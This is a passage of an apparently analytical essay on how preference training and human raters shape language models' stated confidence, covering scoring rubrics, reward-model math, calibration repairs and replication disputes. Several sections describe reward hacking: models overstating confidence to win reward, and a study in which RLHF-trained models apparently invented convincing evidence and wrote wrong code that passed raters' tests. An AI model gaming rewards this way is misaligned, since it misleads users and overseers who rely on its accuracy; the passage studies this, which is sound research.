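Psychologists who have studied the same question with human advisers seem to disagree about the answer. Keren and Teigen (2001) argued in *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?* that lay people want predictions to be as definite as possible, and so prefer a forecaster who says "90%" to one who says "70%". If the event happens 70% of the time, the forecaster who says "70%" gets the better Brier score, but nobody can see that from a single forecast.

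Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argue that uncertainty itself doesn't put people off. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability, or who called one outcome "more likely". When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. But participants disliked a confident-seeming adviser who added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

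A follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), tested whether people act on uncertain advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted outcomes such as the number of points in a football game, then saw the prediction of a statistical model or a human adviser. All of them saw a best guess, such as 45 points, and half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advised one, and earned more if it was accurate. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although in some the difference was too small to rule out chance. Knowing how well the adviser had done before made no difference.

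Both sides can be right, because they compared different things. Keren and Teigen's claim is about high probabilities versus lower ones, while Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared advice that expressed uncertainty with advice that expressed none. People can welcome probabilities and still prefer high ones. According to INSEAD Knowledge, participants in the 2018 studies liked figures such as 73% or 85% better than figures near 50%. The preference for high numbers harms calibration. If raters like percentages but prefer "90%" to "70%", a model trained on their choices will learn to state percentages and to exaggerate them.

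People's reactions to a hedge also depend on whether it expresses the adviser's own doubt, as in "I'm not sure", or the chance of an event, as in "a 70% chance of rain". *When leaders disclose uncertainty* makes a similar distinction between internal and external uncertainty, and notes that earlier research on leaders is mixed, since people value both honesty about doubt and confidence. The hedges that Zhou and colleagues collected from chatbots mostly express personal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which participants in the 2018 studies disliked.

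This makes it risky to apply the advice studies to factual questions. An adviser who gives a range for the score of tomorrow's game loses no credibility, because nobody knows the score yet. But the capital of Mauritania is on record, so even a precise "70%" reveals that the speaker doesn't know it. The advice in the 2023 studies was also good, with ranges based on past data or betting odds, whereas a chatbot's "70%" may be little more than a stock phrase.

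Feedback is another difference between raters and people who deal with the same adviser for years. In their review of earlier work, Gaertig and Simmons note that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they can't easily learn how accurate each has been. Raters are usually in that position. (Zhou and colleagues also ran a repeated game with feedback, in which players quickly learned to use hedges that were reliable.)

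Wording can still affect people's judgments after they learn the truth, however. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, reviews studies in which people decided which of two forecasters had been "more right". They went by the direction of the words rather than the probability implied. "There is a chance" points towards an event and "it is not certain" points away from it, so if the event happens, the forecaster who said "there is a chance" looks better even if both meant 40%.

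The cleanest test for chatbots would show raters the same factual answer in several versions, such as one with no hedge, one with "I'm not sure", one with "70%" and one with "90%", without revealing whether the answer is right. If raters marked down only the "I'm not sure" version, developers could avoid much of the problem by training models to use numbers. If raters also preferred "90%" to "70%", using numbers would not be enough.

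### Asking raters whether the confidence fits

Researchers can also tell raters to judge confidence and correctness together. A widely copied rubric comes from *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of answers scored by an AI model. *Tulu 3* (2024) adapted it, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) give the rubric to an AI judge, which scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how well its confidence matches its correctness, but a person could apply the same rules.

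The scores look sensible one at a time. A right answer gets 5 if it is confident and 4 if it is unsure. A wrong one gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unsure. "I don't know" gets 3. But the averages show that a model would gain nothing by hedging:

| Response | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average at 30% accuracy | Average at 50% | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 5 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
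| Hedged answer | 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If p is the chance of being right, a confident answer scores 1 + 4p on average and a hedged one scores 2 + 2p. Both equal 3, the score for declining, when p is 50%. The model therefore scores best by answering confidently when p is above 50% and declining when it is below. A hedged answer never scores better than both alternatives, so a model that learned to maximise this score would stop hedging.

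Scoring a confident wrong answer 0 instead of 1 would fix this. Confident answers would then average 5p, where p is the chance of being right, and hedging would score best when p is between 1/2 and 2/3. Each level of confidence would be the best choice over its own range of p, as in the three-level marking scheme for multiple-choice tests.

The rubric is too coarse for percentages because it counts every stated confidence above 80% as "high", so a model gets the same score for "81%" as for "100%". It also treats an answer without any hedge as confident, which matches how people responded to plain openings in Zhou and colleagues' study. If a developer uses the scores only to decide which of two answers is better, the size of the penalty for confident errors no longer matters, and a confident right answer always ranks above a hedged right answer, even if the model was only guessing.

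Whoever applies the rubric also has to know whether the answer is right. Melikidze and colleagues give their judge the question and the response but no reference answer. They compared three candidate models on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a judge picks the best response, and the models scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on factual questions. A judge that accepts a wrong answer will also rate its confidence as justified, which can do more harm in training than the missed error alone.

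Another risk is that models learn to express doubt without learning when to do so. To get varied answers, *UltraFeedback* told some models to express uncertainty with phrases such as "I guess" and others to end with a percentage. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) warns that training for "honesty" in this way can simply make models say they are unsure more often. Models trained with the Brier score did learn to give lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong, so the same paper overstates its case when it argues that language models can't express appropriate uncertainty because they lack the capacity for introspection. But the Brier score dep
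ends on whether the answer is right, which a model can ignore when it copies a phrase from an instruction.

A rubric can instead score how well an answer explains its uncertainty. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 out of 5 to a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor". An answer that names the source of the uncertainty, for example by saying that only a chest X-ray could rule out a condition, gets 3. The top score requires the answer to separate established conclusions from probable and possible ones and, where relevant, to suggest a next step. An expert can judge this from one answer, because the missing X-ray is a fact about the case. Training on these scores can therefore teach a model where to hedge, but not whether "probable" should mean 60% or 90%, since that depends on how often such conclusions turn out to be right.

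### Can instructions or training help?

Few studies have directly tested whether training raters reduces these biases. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with incentives to be accurate, or combining several raters' judgements carefully. Zhou and colleagues suggest teaching raters about their possible bias against uncertainty and adding more varied expressions of confidence to the data. Neither team tried its proposals. Zhou and colleagues also consider swapping the labels on some comparisons so that hedged texts win more often, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

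Hosking and colleagues' data offers a partial test of whether instructions change ratings. In their first experiment, the raters who marked errors also scored each output's overall quality. Their scores tracked the errors more closely than those of raters who had never seen the list of errors, so telling people what to look for changes their judgement. But raters can only penalise the errors they notice, and they notice few in assertive text.

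Telling raters to judge each quality separately doesn't fully work either. To check whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues paired some outputs with the wrong prompt. This made the outputs irrelevant but didn't change whether their facts were right, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in these outputs. A bad overall impression seems to lower ratings of factual accuracy, and a confident tone may raise them by making a good impression.

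Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and form one as they rate, from whatever cues are available. Their evidence comes from other kinds of rating. For example, removing the most inconsistent raters from a dataset about harmful content changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They propose that developers collect ratings of different qualities separately, tell raters how to weigh them, and let raters answer "unsure". An "unsure" option could especially help with confident wording, since a rater who hasn't checked a date could choose it instead of guessing from the tone.

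Some studies ask raters about uncertainty directly. *MetaFaith* (2025) had raters judge which of two versions of an assistant conveyed its uncertainty more reliably. Each rater saw three answers from each version to the same question, so they could notice if an assistant sounded confident while giving three different answers. With only one answer from each version, they would have had to judge by style.

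People are much better at judging how confident a text sounds than whether that confidence is justified. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people rated the certainty of model responses in five languages, and the researchers sorted the ratings into weak, moderate and strong. Individual raters agreed with the majority 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language, though the researchers had selected raters who did well on a trial set. A developer could therefore have one person rate how certain an answer sounds and another check the claim with the hedges and emphasis removed, so that a confident tone can't sway the fact-check. A proper scoring rule would then combine the two judgments.

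## What comparisons of two answers teach about confidence

Preference data rarely separates how certain an answer sounds from whether it is true. What a model can learn about calibration from raters' choices depends on what the raters knew. But even if they know every right answer, their choices leave out some of the information a model needs to become calibrated.

### From choices to scores

Statisticians call the formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. To fit the scores r, developers minimise this loss over all the recorded choices:

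loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If the chosen answer is two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has the wrong way round. When raters disagree, the scores settle at a gap that matches the split. If a share s of raters chooses A over B, the average loss is lowest at

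r(A) − r(B) = ln(s / (1 − s))

A 60% share, for example, gives a gap of 0.41.

The reward model is again trained with log loss, a strictly proper scoring rule. If it is well fitted, its scores should therefore be close to calibrated predictions of how often raters will choose an answer, but they don't predict how often the answer is right.

### When the rater can't check the answer

Suppose raters compare two versions of the same answer about the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas, one ending "I am 70% sure" and the other "I am 90% sure". Raters who don't know the date and won't look it up can choose only by the wording. If 60% of them pick "90%", the reward model learns to score that version 0.41 higher. The gap is the same whether the date is right or wrong, because the date's correctness doesn't affect these raters' choices.

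A chatbot trained on these scores gains 0.41 by changing "70%" to "90%", whether it is right on nine in ten such answers or one in ten. Under the Brier score, the same change gains 0.08 on a right answer and loses 0.32 on a wrong one, so it raises the average score only if more than 80% of the answers are right. Because the 0.41 gain doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, training can push stated confidence in only one direction. Confidence will probably rise, since some raters are biased against hedges, but raters who liked modesty would produce underconfidence, also regardless of accuracy.

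A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, with a weight β. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the model's odds of saying "90%" instead of "70%" are its starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers. Suppose the model starts out using the two equally often and β is 0.1. If 53% of raters prefer "90%", the trained model says "90%" in 77% of cases. If 60% prefer it, the trained model says it in 98% of cases. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only measures the preference more precisely.

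### When the rater knows the truth

A sensible rater who has a reference answer would prefer the more confident of two right answers and the less confident of two wrong ones. These preferences determine the order of the rewards but not their sizes.

Here are three rewards that respect the order, with c for stated confidence. The figures are the average reward for a model that is right 60% of the time:

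| Stated confidence | c if right, −c if wrong | c if right, −3c if wrong | 1 − (1 − c)² if right, −c² if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.12 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

With the first reward, the average is pc − (1 − p)c, or (2p − 1)c, where p is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence. This rises with c whenever p is above 50%, so a model with p = 0.6 should claim certainty. Tripling the penalty for wrong answers makes 0% the best choice for the same model. Only the last reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score, has its highest average when the model states 60%. Yet a rater comparing two answers would make the same choices under all three rewards.

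Comparisons of two answers don't show how much extra confidence lowers the reward for a wrong answer relative to how much it raises the reward for a right one. For 60% to be the best confidence for a model that is right 60% of the time, a small increase from there must lower the reward for a wrong answer by 1.5 times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. The higher the confidence, the larger this ratio must be. Comparisons between right answers show only that extra confidence raises the reward, and comparisons between wrong answers show only that it lowers the reward. Comparing right answers with wrong ones doesn't help, because a right answer given with any confidence above 0% beats a wrong one under all three rewards.

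In their definition of a safe reward, Tan and colleagues list the ordering requirement, which they call "interpretability", separately from proper scoring. Every strictly proper rule meets the ordering requirement, but the first two rewards in the table meet it without being proper.

### Could the frequency of choices supply the amounts?

One might object that a reward model could supply the exchange rate, since it learns more than the order of answers. The gaps between its scores come from how often raters choose each answer.

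Let F be the learned gap in favour of "90%" over "70%" when the answer is right, and G the gap in favour of "70%" when it is wrong. Saying "90%" then pays if pF is greater than (1 − p)G, which means that p must be above G/(F + G). For the Brier score, F is 0.08 and G is 0.32, so the switch comes at 80%, halfway between the two figures. Choices would have to produce the same ratio of one to four:

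| Raters choosing "90%" when right | Raters choosing "70%" when wrong | Chance of being right above which "90%" pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 80% |
| 60% | 97% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 23% |

Nothing leads raters to produce the split in the first row. Their split depends on how strongly they feel about the difference between the two answers and how consistently they notice it. A rater who hates being misled will penalize confident errors more reliably than one who thinks 70% and 90% are much the same, but neither is thinking about the exchange rate.

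More careful raters make the amounts even less informative. If everyone chooses "90%" for right answers and "70%" for wrong ones, both shares are 100% and both ideal gaps are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so the final ratio depends on details such as when the developer stops training. A developer could produce the right splits by flipping the labels on some pairs, but would need to know which answers are right, and could then apply the Brier score directly.

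Reward models often can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. Suppose 60% of the answers in a set are right, but the reward model can't separate them from the rest. A rater who knows the truth prefers the "90%" version of the right answers and the "70%" version of the wrong ones. The "90%" version therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained only to maximize that score will say "90%" whenever more than half of such answers are right.

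But the correct probability can still be recovered from the reward gap, because σ(0.41) is 60%. When a rater who knows the truth chooses between two confidence levels for the same answer, they are in effect judging whether the answer is correct, and the reward model learns to predict that judgment. A developer could use the 60% as a target for stated confidence. Ordinary RLHF discards it by rewarding whichever version scores higher.

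### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

Developers do write down rankings like this. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. The rubric that many developers have copied from *UltraFeedback* has the same order, but it also assigns scores from 5 to 1, which the Model Spec does not.

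Those scores matter. All three sets of points below respect OpenAI's order, but they call for quite different behaviour:

| Points, from best outcome to worst | Decline to answer | Hedge | Answer confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |
| 2, 1, 0, −1, −4 | Below 50% | 50% to 75% | Above 75% |
| 5, 4, 0, −1, −10 | Below 20% | 20% to 90% | Above 90% |

The percentages are the model's chance of being right. The top row has the same even spacing as the rubric, so hedging is never strictly the best choice there either.

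OpenAI added that the ranking was no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that the model should instead use reasoning and tools to become more certain. Its rule of thumb was that a model should express doubt whenever this would, or should, change what the user does, and be more cautious where a mistake could cause serious harm. In effect, the penalty for a confident error depends on the situation, and a single ranking can't represent this.

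The worked examples in the Spec confirm that the amounts vary. For a hard competition problem in mathematics, a wrong answer with an honest warning about a doubtful assumption counts as having "minor issues", and so does admitting failure after several attempts. A confident wrong solution is a violation, as is saying that the question is too hard without trying. But when a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a string of characters that a computer calculates easily, a wrong hash is a violation even if the model hedges it with "I believe", though a note says the unhedged version is worse. Both examples rank a hedged error above a confident one, but the hedged error is rated more severely in the hash example.

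The Spec also told models not to give percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. Models were to use phrases such as "I'm not sure" when they had no leading guess, and "I think" when their leading guess had a decent chance of being wrong. Such wording may suit conversation, but it makes calibration harder to check.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and it isn't clear whether the new version keeps the ranking. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, which suggests the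 general approach to uncertainty remains. But OpenAI dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and advice on when to say "I think" could easily count as style. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so even if the ranking remains, it describes a goal and not a measured result.

### Models before and after preference training

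Researchers suspected early on that preference training harms calibration. Two of the papers often cited for this are *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites both as evidence that models become overconfident after RLHF, perhaps because training concentrates their probability on fewer outputs.

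That explanation concerns the probabilities a model assigns internally to its words, which needn't match the confidence it states. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested both in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude after RLHF. On three sets of questions, stated confidence was typically better calibrated, often with half the ECE. So even if RLHF has left a model's internal probabilities poorly calibrated, its stated confidence may not be equally bad.

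Leng and colleagues compared the confidence that two models stated before and after preference training. Llama-3-8B was trained with PPO, and Tulu-2-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot on the raters' choices without building a separate reward model. Both versions of each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread fairly widely before preference training and were mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

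Leng and colleagues also report that PPO made calibration worse overall, but their figures are mixed. They tested Llama on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ECE was lower after PPO in nine of the 12 comparisons. ECE fell because accuracy rose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

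We can roughly separate the change in confidence from the change in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. By this estimate, Llama's average confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The rises are small partly because the estimates before PPO were already between 86% and 99%. PPO therefore made the model more confident, but in most cases its accuracy improved by more.

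### How reward models score a stated number

To find out where the extra confidence came from, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better response ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added an instruction that explained the confidence scale and attached a random confidence score to the end of each response. There were four conditions:

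| Condition | What the reward model compared |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen and rejected responses, with no confidence scores |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen response with a score of 0 to 3, rejected response with 7 to 10 |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen response with a high score and with a low one |
| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected response with a high score and with a low one |

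The main experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, and the DPO version of Tulu-2, which can serve as a reward model because DPO implicitly assigns a score to every response. When given only the answers, both models usually scored the chosen response higher. Reversing the confidence scores made them score the rejected response higher much more often. When the two responses were identical except for their confidence scores, both models consistently gave the higher reward to the one with higher confidence, even when the response was the rejected one.

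The last condition gives the strongest evidence. The text is the same on both sides, so length, tone and content can't explain the result, and the response deserved less confidence. The reward model pushes confidence in one direction, as the rater who can't check does.

The origin of this bias is less obvious. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no requests for a confidence score and no answers that give one, so raters had hardly ever chosen between "3" and "9". A plausible explanation is that the reward models treat stated confidence as evidence of quality. In ordinary text, hedged answers are wrong more often, so a reward model that can't check a claim may predict that raters will choose an answer less often if it comes with "Confidence: 2". That prediction may be reasonable, but using it as a training reward is harmful because the chatbot can earn more reward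 by stating higher confidence without improving its answer.

### Repairing the reward model

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, neither of which needs verdicts on correctness. PPO-M changes the reward model. They take pairs in which the chosen response is clearly better, attach a high and a low confidence score to each response, and fine-tune an existing reward model with this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

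This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the knowledgeable rater's ranking, with "chosen" in place of "right" and "rejected" in place of "wrong", so it also leaves the amounts open. If the reward model can't classify a response as chosen or rejected, and such responses are chosen 60% of the time, it will learn to favour the high score. The loss also doesn't train it to prefer a 7 to a 10, since the high scores are random.

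PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards, A. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − A)(s − 0.5)

After each batch, the average moves a tenth of the way towards the new batch's mean. Confidence raises the reward for a response that scores above the average and lowers it for one that scores below.

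The formula can be rearranged as A + 2s(r̂ − A), so confidence works like the size of a bet on beating the average. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below it. Its expected reward is A + 0.4s, which is highest at full confidence even though the chance of beating the average is only 60%. The earlier reward of c or −c has the same flaw. In theory, PPO-C should push confidence to 100% when a response is expected to score above the average and to 0% when it is expected to score below it.

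PPO-C also treats an answer as right only if it scores above average. If a model gets 90% of an easy set of questions right, some of its right answers will score below average, and PPO-C will lower the model's confidence in them.

### What the repairs achieved

Leng and colleagues trained on 20,480 prompts and, for both repairs, asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They also ran a control with the same prompts as PPO-M but with the unrepaired reward model. On GSM8K with reasoning, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, which matches the difference between the control's 74.3% and PPO-M's 77.0%. By the rough estimate above, average confidence fell by less than four points, from almost 100% to about 96%, so some of the improvement in ECE came from Llama answering more questions correctly.

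Here is Llama's ECE on all six tests when it answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Before PPO | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
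| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Both repairs beat ordinary PPO every time, and PPO-C does better than PPO-M on every dataset except SciQ. The remaining calibration errors are large where the model is often wrong. On GSM8K without reasoning, the model got only about one problem in ten right and hardly lowered its confidence.

The repairs also did not teach this model to recognise its own mistakes. AUROC averaged 0.55 over the six tests after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.54 after PPO-C, all barely above chance. In these tests, the gain in calibration came almost entirely from lower confidence overall, although Leng and colleagues describe AUROC as consistently higher with their methods. Llama's general usefulness changed little. It scored 8.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills, after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

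On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C did not drive confidence to the extremes, contrary to the theory's prediction. If every stated confidence were 0% or 100%, ECE would equal the share of answers given the wrong extreme. An ECE of 0.046 at 77% accuracy would then be possible only if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The measured AUROC was 0.58, so many of the stated confidences must have fallen between the extremes.

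The most likely reason is that training stopped long before confidence reached its theoretical end point. The model began far too confident, so any reward that lowered its confidence in weaker answers would improve ECE for a while. With more training, the same reward could make confidence too low, so a developer using PPO-C would have to watch for this and stop in time. With a proper scoring rule, the pressure to change confidence weakens as confidence approaches the correct level.

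Leng and colleagues got better discrimination when they added the PPO-M loss to DPO, in a method they call CDPO. They applied it to a Mistral model with seven billion parameters that had already gone through DPO. To check whether the extra data alone explained the gains, they also trained a version with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. These are averages over the six tests, with reasoning:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
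|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| More DPO on the new pairs | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| CDPO | 0.18 | 0.66 |

About 60% of the improvement in ECE came from the extra pairs, but the confidence comparisons helped further. This time the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC on GSM8K rising from 0.53 to 0.72. Comparisons can therefore carry information about correctness as long as the preferred confidence depends on the quality of the answer.

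These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about current chatbots. The labels are another limitation, because Leng and colleagues train the reward model on which response in each pair was preferred, not on which responses are true. If raters preferred a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, both PPO-M and CDPO would teach the model to be confident in the wrong answer.

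## When the rater's verdict is mistaken

Raters who mark each answer right or wrong provide the verdicts that a proper scoring rule needs, which comparisons don't. But raters make mistakes, so a model trained on their verdicts learns how often raters approve its answers, which may differ from how often the answers are right.

### The best confidence is the chance of approval

Suppose raters pass a share a of the wrong answers and fail a share b of the right ones. If an answer has probability p of being right, its chance of approval is

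approval = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The Brier score rewards a model for stating the probability of whatever outcome the developer uses, and here that outcome is approval. The table uses illustrative raters who pass 30% of wrong answers and fail 5% of right ones:

| Chance of being right | Chance of approval (best stated confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 92% |
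| 100% | 95% |

The model does best by overstating its confidence when its chance of being right is below about 86% and understating it when the chance is higher. A developer who used the same raters to test the model wouldn't notice the miscalibration, because the raters would approve 69% of the answers it gave with 69% confidence.

Such errors do less harm when the goal of training is accuracy. Approval rises with p as long as a + b is less than 1, so right answers still earn more on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that under this condition, where raters pass a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, noisy verdicts mostly slow learning. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but that errors a model can learn to trigger do lasting harm. For calibration, even random errors change the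 confidence that training rewards, so more training only brings the model's stated confidence closer to 69%.

If raters' error rates are the same for every answer, the model can still rank its answers correctly, but the ranking can be wrong if the rates differ between subjects. For example, raters might pass every right answer, half of the wrong answers about law, and a tenth of the wrong answers about arithmetic. A model that is right on 60% of law questions and 70% of arithmetic questions then does best by stating 80% confidence on law and 73% on arithmetic, even though it is right more often on arithmetic.

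### When stated confidence sways the rater

Raters miss more errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues found, so a may rise with the model's confidence. For illustration, let a = 0.5q, where q is the stated confidence, and let b = 0. Raters then pass 30% of the wrong answers given with 60% confidence and half of those given with 100%. If the model is right 60% of the time,

approval = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5q = 0.6 + 0.2q

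Putting this into the expected Brier loss gives

loss = approval × (1 − q)² + (1 − approval) × q² = 0.6 − q + 0.6q²

The loss is lowest at q = 1/1.2, or about 0.83:

| Stated confidence | Approved | Right | Brier loss | Approval minus Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% | 0.216 | 0.504 |
| 75% | 75% | 60% | 0.188 | 0.563 |
| 83% | 77% | 60% | 0.183 | 0.583 |
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 0.200 | 0.600 |

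At 75%, stated confidence matches approval exactly. Going up to 83% still pays, because it makes approval more likely and therefore easier to predict.

The last column adds a bonus for approved answers, which keeps a model from failing on purpose. With fallible raters, this bonus rewards approval instead of correctness. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the total is 1.2q − 0.6q², which is highest at q = 1. For any chance p, the total is p(2q − q²), so the model does best by claiming certainty about every answer that has any chance of being right.

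The size of the effect depends on how easily confidence sways the raters. If a were 0.25q instead, the best confidence for the same model would be 69% with the Brier score alone and 75% with the bonus.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect their own outcomes, as when predicting a bank run leads customers to withdraw their money. They call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it is public. In the example above, 75% is the fixed point. They prove that for any strictly proper rule there are cases where the only fixed point doesn't get the best score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also shows that proper rules can reward manipulation.

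Both papers offer scoring rules that reduce the problem for yes-or-no outcomes. Another option is to fit the model's confidence to a batch of past verdicts, collect new verdicts and repeat, which would bring the stated confidence in the example to 75%. But that is the chance that the rater approves an answer, while only 60% of the answers are right. Hiding the stated confidence from the rater works better, though the rest of the answer can still sway the verdict.

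### Can training raise approval without raising correctness?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

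They trained both with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, a general one fitted to votes from an online arena and a task-specific one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, to imitate the few simple tests that people tend to write.

Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judge outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. Readers had three minutes per answer to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Correctness barely improved, but approval did:

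| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so changes in which questions it got wrong don't affect the comparison. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong yet pass all of a rater's tests. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort.

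If a model is right half the time and raters never mark a right answer wrong, increasing *a* from 46.7% to 70.2% raises the best stated confidence from 73% to 85%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the result in a later replication attempt, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

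They reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and switching to Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the version with the task-specific reward model. The code for the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though they doubt this explains most of the effect on that task.

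Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. The reading experiment is best taken as evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge can identify the right answer. It is much weaker evidence about training where both have the facts, and the rerun suggests that being right is rewarded in that case.

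### Using the rater's own probability

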